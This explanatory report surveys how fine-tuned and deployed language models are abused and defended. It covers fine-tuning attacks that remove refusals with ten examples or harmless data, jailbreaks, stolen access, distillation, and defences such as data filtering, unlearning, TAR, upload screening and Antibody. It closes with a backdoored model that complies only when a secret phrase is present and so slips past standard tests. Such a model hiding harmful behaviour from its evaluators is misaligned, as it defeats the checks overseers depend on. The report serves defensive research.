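# Preventing abuse of fine-tuned and deployed language models: where investment is needed

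## What abuse after fine-tuning and deployment is, and where it can be stopped

A large language model is a computer program that answers written requests with text, code or, increasingly, actions on a computer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek build these models and commonly train them to refuse requests for help with fraud, hacking or weapons. Abuse means getting that help from a finished model anyway. An abuser might retrain the model until it stops refusing, word a request so that the model doesn't refuse it, or use somebody else's account. Copying a model's abilities by sending it an enormous number of requests also counts as abuse, partly because the copy may lack the original's protections.

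### How a model learns to refuse

A language model consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and together the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

Developers set the weights in two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, including whatever its training text contained about pathogens or breaking into computers. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that knowledge, and it is mostly where the model learns to refuse requests.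 Developers train it on examples of good answers and reward the answers that human raters prefer.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model to get better drafts, or a hospital to get better notes. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can use the same technique to undo that training.

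Attackers don't have to change a model much, because safety training mostly affects how its answers begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) examined harmful answers to harmful requests. At each token (a word or part of a word), they measured how far safety training had moved the model's probabilities for the next token. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. For both the Llama and the Gemma models, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Even a model with no safety training looks safe if its answer starts with a phrase such as "I cannot". *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this shallow effect to the way models generate text, in which each token has to fit the ones before it, so an answer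 tends to continue as it began.

When fine-tuning removes a model's guardrails, its underlying abilities remain. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Peter Henderson, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, describes two models that were fine-tuned on a handful of harmful examples. Both then complied with requests for malware and bomb-making instructions, although the examples had covered neither task. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had removed the guardrails and uncovered behaviour that was already there. Earlier studies reviewed in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also support this conclusion. A model may still represent a request as harmful internally while it writes the harmful answer, so recognising harm and acting on it seem to be separate.

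The Stanford experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat, which are now old. But in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a range of attacks on newer open models and found that even entirely harmless training examples could weaken refusals. Some other attacks that had worked on earlier models now had little effect.

### Open-weight and closed models

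An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A closed model stays on the servers of its provider, the company that runs it for others to use. Providers offer increasing levels of access to closed models, from a chatbot app, to an interface that accepts requests from customers' own software, to a fine-tuning service, where customers upload examples and the provider trains a private version of the model for them. Customers of a fine-tuning service can change the model's weights without seeing them, so the Stanford HAI brief considers closed models with such services much closer to open ones in risk.

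Developers of open-weight models often keep the training data and code private, so open-weight is not the same as open-source. Many attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but they can do little to enforce it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

The most important fact about open-weight models for abuse is that nobody can take back a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.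 But open weights also let outsiders study a model closely, adapt it to neglected languages and keep sensitive data on their own machines.

### Five routes of abuse

The first route is a provider's fine-tuning service. The abuser uploads training examples chosen to undo a closed model's refusals and gets back a version that complies with harmful requests. In the Stanford experiments, this took ten examples and less than 20 cents on OpenAI's service. The researchers were demonstrating the risk, but a malicious customer would have had the same access.

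With an open-weight model, an abuser can skip the provider and tamper with the downloaded weights directly. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have versions fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards (measures that make a model or service refuse, block or report harmful use). Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Some abusers want a downloaded model mainly because no provider monitors its use. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* describes a suspected China-linked espionage group that installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had breached. The model ran on the victims' computing power, and no AI company saw the requests.

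Plenty of abuse needs no change to the model. Someone opens an ordinary account and asks for help, perhaps using a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer what it was trained to refuse) or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they are a poor guide to everyday misuse.

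Other abusers use an account that somebody else pays for, which Google Threat Intelligence Group calls LLMjacking in *The Rise of LLMjacking* (2026). Thieves steal login details or access keys, then run models on the victim's account or resell the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one incident in which a reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while a single company was charged almost $1 million. Several victims had never switched on the AI services they were paying for.

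The last route is mass querying to copy a model. Distillation, or training one model on the answers of a stronger one, is a normal way for developers to make cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes abuse when a competitor does it in secret and against the provider's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also argues that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The company has an obvious commercial interest in this prediction, but it is plausible, because someone who trains on a model's useful answers has no particular reason to copy its refusals. Copying can also make tampering easier. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, allege in a joint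 advisory of September 2026 that DeepSeek used distilled data to train R1, which anyone can now download.

An attacker could also steal a closed model's weights, which would give them everything that downloading open weights gives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case up to December 2025. Google has since reported thefts of organisations' proprietary models, according to Techzine.

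### Who can stop what

Li and colleagues observe that a defender can step in anywhere an attacker can reach (training data, weights, interfaces). The organisation able to do so may differ from one place to another.

| Route | Where someone can intervene | Who controls that point |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | Checks on customers and their uploaded data; limits on what training may change; tests of the finished version | Provider |
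| Tampering with downloaded weights | Choice of training data; training that makes safeguards harder to remove; the decision to release | Developer |
| | Removal of harmful versions from download sites | Hosting site |
| | Release rules, liability, controls on chips | Government |
| Ordinary account | Refusal training | Developer |
| | Filters on requests and answers; monitoring; account bans | Provider |
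| Stolen or resold access | Stronger logins, spending caps, searches for leaked keys | Account owner, who is the potential victim |
| | Detection of unusual use | Provider or cloud platform |
| Mass querying | Identity checks, rate limits (caps on use per account), altered answers to suspected copiers | Provider, cloud platform or reseller |
| Any route | Screening of DNA orders, software repairs, backups | Government, suppliers and potential victims |

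The provider of a closed model can act against abuse at several points, and it can keep adjusting its defences after launch. For an open-weight model, almost all of the work falls to the developer before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) sorts safeguards by how much control they require over the place where a model runs. Access restrictions and controls on the model's inputs and outputs both fail once the weights are public. Even if the developer publishes a good filter with the model, an abuser won't run it.

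Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down harmful versions. This hinders many casual users, but anyone with a saved copy can post it somewhere else. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that governments make commercial distributors of open-weight models liable for foreseeable harm, and move controls from the models to the hardware that runs them, since officials can trace chips far more easily than files. It also warns that closing access without other measures pushes the problem into places that are harder to see.

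Some abuse is visible only when several organisations combine their information. A copying campaign that spreads its requests over many accounts, cloud platforms and resellers may look unremarkable to each organisation alone. This is why the NSA, CISA and FBI ask US companies in their advisory to compare what they see.

### What counts as investment

Investment here includes research grants, salaries, computing and the patience of honest users, and the mix differs a lot between measures. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can take little computing. Casper and colleagues cite one method that used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. Filters on a live service need extra computing for as long as the service runs, and monitoring needs investigators. All of these measures make mistakes that affect legitimate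 customers, especially over dual-use requests, which could serve lawful or harmful ends. For example, a question about weak points in a country's biothreat response could come from a health official or from someone planning an attack. Account bans can also block safety researchers who probe models for flaws.

Private organisations seem to have little incentive to pay for some of this work. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. Six described some selection of training data for safety, one reported tests of what happens after tampering, and none mentioned training against tampering. Companies may have done work they did not document, but leaving it out hardly suggests that it was a priority. The benefits of defences in wider society are spread so widely that no single organisation gains much by paying for them. By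 early 2026, industry-linked initiatives had promised tens of millions of dollars for this kind of resilience, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while companies were putting hundreds of billions into AI infrastructure.

### Five views on where to spend next

Casper and colleagues, 22 researchers from universities, companies and the UK AI Security Institute, argue for building protection into a model's weights. Users can switch off any safeguard outside a downloaded model, and nobody can recall or centrally monitor the copies.

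Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM argue in a Stanford HAI brief that developers should invest more in protecting the fine-tuning process. In their view, a company that trains its model carefully and then lets customers retrain it is acting at odds with its own guardrails.

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team assumes that determined abusers will keep testing any safeguard, so it focuses on finding them, shutting down their operations, and sharing what it learns with other companies and the authorities. The US security agencies recommend much the same against copying.

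Supporters of access limits prefer to decide in advance who gets a powerful model and how much of it they can use. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations want developers to open models in tiers as evidence of safety accumulates. Google's analysts urge account owners to secure their keys and cap their spending.

Because some abuse is expected to get through whatever developers do, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an important role to defences outside the model that help society absorb and recover from harm. Its examples include DNA-order screening and offline backups, but it leaves policymakers to decide whether and how to fund such measures.

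Hardly anyone in these groups wants only one of the five. Casper and colleagues call each of their own methods imperfect and recommend using them "in concert", and Özcan and colleagues ask for technical safeguards and public preparedness along with their tiers. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supports layering with test results in which sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. The disagreement is over where to spend additional money, and much of it depends on displacement, the share of blocked abusers who move to another model or route. If most give up, a provider's heavy spending on its own service prevents real harm, but if most move, it mainly protects that service.

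## The case for building protection into the model's weights

Filters and account bans stop working once someone has downloaded a model, but what the model learned in training comes with the download. This is the main reason to fund work on what models learn and on making them harder to retrain.

Supporters of this view accept that the protection may not last. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so they aim to make harmful fine-tuning too much work for most people. There is a limit to how much work is worth imposing. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume that an attacker won't spend a large fraction of what it cost to train the model, since at that point the attacker could train one without safeguards. They also give developers a self-interested reason to protect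 their models. Under American-style tort law, a company that releases a model anyone can easily turn to serious harm may have failed to take reasonable care.

### What a defence has to achieve

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) call a model immunized if it meets four conditions: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability.

To define resistance to an attack, the defender chooses a measure of harmfulness, f, and its highest acceptable value, φ. A model has strong resistance if f stays at or below φ however many training steps the attacker takes. Weak resistance only requires that pushing f above φ takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. The methods tested so far offer weak resistance at best.

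Stability requires the immunized model to perform about as well as the original on harmless tasks. Without this requirement, developers could easily achieve resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, but the model would be useless.

A defence has to generalize because the defender won't have the attacker's training examples. If it was built with one set of harmful examples, it has to hold against different examples from the same field, and ideally against other kinds of harm too. Otherwise the attacker can defeat it just by finding new data.

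Trainability means that honest users can still fine-tune the model for harmless work at about the usual speed. Rosati and colleagues call this condition optional, because a model that nobody can retrain is still protected against malicious retraining. But companies and researchers want open weights largely so they can adapt them. If a defence blocked that, many well-meaning people would have a reason to break it. A defence that developers will use probably needs to meet all four conditions.

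### Filtering the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker who removes the refusals can get at it. With data filtering, developers remove text on a dangerous subject before pre-training, so the model never learns the subject and an attacker has to teach it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The results are the makers' own, and O'Brien and Casper are also among those who argue for the approach. Their filter worked as follows:

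1. A language model read 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and listed their key terms.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the pre-training documents passed without further checks because they didn't contain enough of them.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents in context and estimated how likely each was to contain hazardous material. This step can rescue a harmless article that happens to mention pathogens.
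4. The researchers discarded documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

They skipped the classifier for the main part of pre-training and dropped every document that the term search flagged, which was 8.42% of the total. In a final stage of training on higher-quality text, the term search alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model.

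The models had 6.9 billion weights each, which is small by current standards, and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested their knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that are close to dangerous ones. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, when guessing should get 25%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version in which they couldn't compare the options. Their scores on other subjects, reading and common sense showed no overall decline.

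O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 hazardous documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pre-training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal states when it processes hazardous text. It failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, whereas the filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge from the same articles.

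Running ten thousand steps doesn't cost much. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the price of reversing the safeguard at under $100 for someone who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding the data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous text should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. That difficulty could stop an amateur, but it seems much less likely to stop a laboratory with its own biologists. Nobody has measured how good the data would have to be to reverse the safeguard.

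Instead of fine-tuning the model, an attacker can also give it a scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking helped here, so it complements filtering, but no combination of methods withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. It is unclear how much this matters. A person who can find the right paper could read it without a model, though an expert will get more out of a search than a novice, and the same may be true of models. The provider of a closed model could even make use of this weakness by filtering the training data and giving only vetted users access to a database of what it removed.

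### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had less success filtering the training data for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data hadn't been cut in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing and tested them on biology. They expected gpt-oss to do worse, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict, and they wrote that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

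The most likely explanation is that gpt-oss could still learn the same facts from the half of the biology data that remained, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their search had flagged. The halving is also the only difference in biology data that Wallace and colleagues describe between the two models. So the result is good evidence against thinning out a subject, but rather weak evidence against removing it thoroughly.

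The available experiments suggest that filtering training data works better as models grow, at least for small models. This is evidence against the worry that large models learn so efficiently that a few missed documents are enough to teach them a filtered subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep medicine out of them, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens, so they could cut a medical passage and keep the rest of the document. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the compute. In both cases the gap grew with model size.

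Removing medical tokens from the training data also made Rathi and Radford's models easier to control. After refusal training, these models refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and didn't start refusing ordinary ones. This may be surprising, since a model would seem to need to understand a subject in order to refuse questions about it. The researchers suspect that a model can easily tell familiar material from unfamiliar material. Filtering by documents worked less well, and the resulting model refused many harmless requests.

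### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering depends on labels, and labels for billions of documents are never very good. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The paper proposes training the model on everything and controlling which weights store the dangerous knowledge. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. When the model trains on text labelled as dangerous, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text labelled as safe, those weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Before release, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

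Mislabelled text does less damage when some weights are reserved for the subject to be removed. Once these have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the subject also changes mostly the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues tried this by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 92 million tokens to relearn the subject, the same as a strictly filtered model. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%.

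Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. A developer could delete the risky modules from an open release and keep them for trusted customers on its own servers, without paying to train several models. In their tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had about the same effect as filtering the subject out of the training data. However, they gave the simulated attacker only about half a million tokens, and they say that an attacker with more should recover some of the lost ability.

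### Biology is easier to remove than hacking

Biological weapons are a favourable case for all of these methods because the dangerous part consists largely of precise facts found in a fairly small set of specialised documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering works for biology but has a poor record with toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. A model needs no special knowledge to be rude or compliant. Removing examples of bad behaviour from its training data can even make it less robust, perhaps because it never learns what to avoid.

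Cybersecurity is difficult for a different reason. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills whether the aim is to repair or exploit it, and those skills build on ordinary programming. A filter that removed everything useful to an attacker would probably also remove much of the code and documentation that make a model useful to programmers. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defence. Roland and colleagues go a bit further and say that clean separation may be impossible with any method when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one.

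The test of the cybersecurity module doesn't show whether removing it stops the model from hacking. The module was trained on research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted similar text after the module was removed. Knowledge of general code stayed in the core of the model, so a model that predicts security papers badly might still be quite good at breaking into a computer.

In biology, too, the knowledge behind vaccines is close to the knowledge behind weapons, so a strict filter will take a useful tool away from some legitimate researchers. But a developer can leave out most of virology and still have a product that most customers want, which would hardly be possible if it left out programming.

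### Unlearning

Developers often discover a dangerous ability only after they have trained the model, when filtering the training data would mean training it again from scratch. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge from the finished model. A widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model on two collections of text, one harmless and one hazardous. It keeps the model's internal states close to what they were on the harmless text and pushes them towards a random direction on the hazardous text, so that the model can't make use of the hazardous content.

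Unlearning takes much less compute than new pre-training, and an unlearned model does well on tests of whether the knowledge was removed until someone fine-tunes it. When Tamirisa and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its score on hazardous biology questions fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above chance. Fine-tuning attacks brought the average back up to 64.9%, so RMU had apparently made the knowledge hard to reach without removing it. Rathi and Radford found that an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical knowledge to their best filtered model as to one treated with RMU.

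### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to fix this weakness with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Ordinary unlearning adjusts the model to do badly on hazardous questions, whereas TAR also aims to keep it doing badly after an attacker has fine-tuned it.

The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard such as unlearning, and then runs two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker takes the current weights and fine-tunes them on harmful data for 64 steps. The outer loop tests the attacked version and works out how the starting weights should change so that the attack would have gained less. It makes a small change in that direction, throws the attacked version away and begins again with new attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the outer loop 750 times for hazardous knowledge. With the notation slightly simplified,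 the objective is:

minimize over θ:  λ₁ · E[ R(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · K(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights the developer will release, and attack(θ) for the same weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. E means the average over many attacks. R is a penalty that is high when the attacked model has become dangerous. K is a penalty that is high when the released model has become worse at ordinary text or when its internal states on such text have drifted from where they started. The two λs set how much each penalty counts, and for biology the researchers made R count four times as much as K. The goal is to find starting weights from which attackers, on average, gain as little as possible, while the model stays useful to everyone else.

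The choice of R matters a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spreads its predictions over many possible next tokens. With enough training, this effect lasted for the whole simulated attack. When they tried the more obvious option of making the attacker's training error as large as possible, the model learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered.

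They then tested the finished models against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which they hadn't used in training. Most of the attacks ran for 500 steps. The table gives their own results as percentages of correct answers. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Hazardous questions, no defence | RMU, before → after attack | TAR, before → after attack | Other subjects, no defence → TAR |
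|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR resists these attacks far better than RMU, but it does poorly on stability. The last column shows a loss of roughly 8 to 13 points on subjects unrelated to weapons, which is a lot to ask of a developer whose competitors don't accept the same loss. The good result for cybersecurity also calls for caution, because the questions test facts, while hacking is mostly a skill. The measure of general ability leaves out subjects related to cybersecurity, so it can't show how much legitimate security knowledge the model lost.

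TAR was also less reliable against fine-tuning methods that change only a small number of weights, and against some training speeds that the simulated attackers hadn't used. It was much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping knowledge out of the model. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against a TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. This fits the pattern with filtering, where missing knowledge is harder to restore than willingness to help.

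### What further research could add

Newer methods still face the same compromise. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that its method, BECON, slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, and that greater resistance comes with a larger loss of general performance. Independent tests by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), described in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, found that existing methods overfit to the attacks they were trained on.

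Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could train against a wider range of attacks, run tamper-resistance training for much longer, or build it into pre-training. They also suggest that researchers could study models trained on filtered data to learn how a network that never acquired the knowledge differs internally, and then try to reproduce those differences in models that already have it. None of these approaches is certain to work, and they acknowledge that there may be fundamental limits to what anyone can remove after pre-training.

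In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies already treat filtering as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but will stop working as models improve, because a capable model can reason its way through dangerous material that a user supplies. He thinks developers lack the science to solve this and can't make up for it just by doing more of what they do now. He wants those who depend on open weights to invest heavily in tamper resistance immediately, before fears about dangerous abilities threaten open releases.

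## The case for guarding fine-tuning services

When a provider fine-tunes a closed model for a customer, it receives the training examples, runs the training on its own computers, can test the result before giving the customer access, and handles every request the customer later sends. If it discovers abuse at any of these points, it can reject the job or delete the model. Because the provider keeps the weights, the abuser has no copy to keep using.

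Supporters therefore think a well-guarded service could stop people from retraining even a provider's strongest models. The January 2024 Stanford HAI brief recommends that developers invest more in this area, but acknowledges that no measure then available could guarantee success. Most of the defences described below are newer.

### What fine-tuning did to early models

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. Within two months, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported the experiments behind the Stanford brief. The researchers gathered 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

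Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. A hundred examples raised it to 91.8%, so nearly all of the increase came with the first ten. The rate for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat rose somewhat less, from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and 80.0% with a hundred.

Harmless data weakened refusals too. After one pass over Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. It started higher here because the researchers gave the model different standing instructions. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget part of its safety training, or that learning to be helpful conflicts with learning to refuse. An honest customer, such as a company building a chatbot for schools, could therefore end up with an unsafe model and not notice, so a provider can't treat weakened refusals as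 proof of bad intent.

In 2025, *Jailbreak-Tuning* reported that customers could still fine-tune models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic into versions that complied with seriously harmful requests.

### Screening uploads

A provider's first chance to stop abuse is when the customer uploads the data. On Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, an automatic check looks for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, but not hacking or fraud. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails and the customer isn't charged, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. The customer learns which categories caused the failure, which helps honest customers fix their data and presumably helps abusers too.

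In the 2023 experiments, OpenAI's screening stopped none of the 100 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues then ran the same examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Two filters from other makers flagged at most 27%. But GPT-4 flagged all 100 when the researchers gave it the usage policy and a scoring guide. So a good part of the problem was a weak filter, which a provider could fix by paying for a better one.

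Better filters help much less when each training example is harmless by itself. The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples with no harmful content, and its harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. Neither the filters nor GPT-4 flagged any of the ten.

Screening also requires a provider to inspect data that may be confidential, such as a hospital's notes. Microsoft tries to limit this problem by running its checks in private workspaces and not storing the training data for them. Screening is still worth doing because it costs little to run and stops careless abusers, but a provider can't rely on it against anyone who has read the research.

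### Limiting what training can change

Since the provider runs the training, it can also change how the model learns from whatever gets past the filter. The simplest method is to mix in examples of refusals. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these to their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Adding 500 refusals to the harmless Alpaca data lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better. In every case, the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning.

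*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to make fine-tuning ignore harmful examples. Before customers fine-tune the model, the provider estimates how much a small change to its weights would reduce its error on harmful answers, and trains the model to make that reduction as small as possible. Fine-tuning works by adjusting weights to reduce error, so harmful examples that a customer uploads later should have little effect.

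During the customer's training, the method then gives more weight to some examples than to others. For each request x and the customer's answer y, it computes a score:

r = log [ P(y | x) / P(refusal | x) ]

Here P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the customer's answer, and P(refusal | x) is the probability that it gives to a stock refusal. A model with sound safety training finds a refusal likelier than a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores. The model learns from a small batch of examples at a time, and the weight of example i in its batch is:

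wᵢ = exp(rᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole batch, and τ sets how sharply the method separates high scores from low ones. The model then learns mostly from the examples with large weights. The provider also trains the model beforehand to keep refusing after a simulated step of harmful training, so that the scores stay reliable.

In the main test, 20% of the customer's examples were harmful. A moderation model checked answers to 699 malicious prompts, and the harmful score is the percentage of answers it flagged. For Llama-2-7B, the average harmful score over four customer tasks was 33.57% with ordinary fine-tuning and 7.04% with Antibody, which also performed slightly better on the tasks. When the customer's task was maths problems, the average harmful score over three models fell from 23.51% to 0.92%.

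Antibody did much worse when the customer's data consisted of general instructions. The harmful score was still 24.18%, compared with 39.48% with no defence and 11.44% with an older method, Lisa. A possible reason, based on the paper's analysis, is that training on one kind of text mostly affects answers to similar text, and general instructions look more like harmful requests than maths problems do. This is a fairly serious weakness, because many customers want a general assistant.

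Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, work on the model's attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to one token, often the first, regardless of its meaning. Researchers call this token an attention sink. For each head, Liu and colleagues measured the attention going to the sink on harmful answers and subtracted the attention going to it on refusals. As they put more harmful examples into the training data, this difference became positive for more heads. Their method therefore penalises positive differences during fine-tuning:

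minimize over w:  f(w) + λ · average over heads of max(0, dₕ)

In this formula, w is the model's weights, f(w) is the ordinary training error on the customer's data, dₕ is the difference for head h, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

When 10% of the customer's examples were harmful, Surgery reduced the harmful score of Llama-3-8B from 27.6% to 8.9%, compared with 14.8% for the best competing method. Accuracy on the customer's maths task rose from 64.7% to 68.5%, and training took about 14 minutes instead of 11. When all the customer's data was harmless, Surgery still reduced the harmful score from 15.1% to 5.5%, so honest customers would benefit too.

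These results are better supported than the explanation for them. In one test, the number of heads with a positive difference rose only from 553 to 580 when the harmful share went from zero to half, and the paper gives contradictory accounts of what happened when the researchers switched such heads off.

Surgery also weakens if training changes the model too quickly. Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, to ten times its usual value. The harmful score was then 23.3%, and maths accuracy collapsed to 6.2%. A provider can refuse to train at such a rate. In 2023, for example, OpenAI let customers choose only the number of passes over their data, not the learning rate.

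Providers can't yet rely heavily on either method. The researchers tested them on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and in the comparisons with other defences at most a quarter of the training data was harmful. A malicious customer has no reason to include so much harmless data. The weights Antibody gives the examples in a batch add up to one, so it can't suppress them all if every example is harmful. The main experiments also used openly harmful examples, which a good filter should catch anyway. Researchers still need to test how these methods cope with data that gets through the filter, which is what providers most need to know.

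### Examining the tuned model before release

A provider can also test the fine-tuned model instead of changing how it trains the model. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, self-harm and sexual content involving minors. If too many answers in any category fail, the company blocks the model, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. Microsoft tests the new model through simulated conversations and blocks it in much the same way.

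Standard tests can miss a model that misbehaves only under conditions its maker has chosen. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that complied with harmful requests when they contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the phrase, close to that of the original model, and 63.3% with it.

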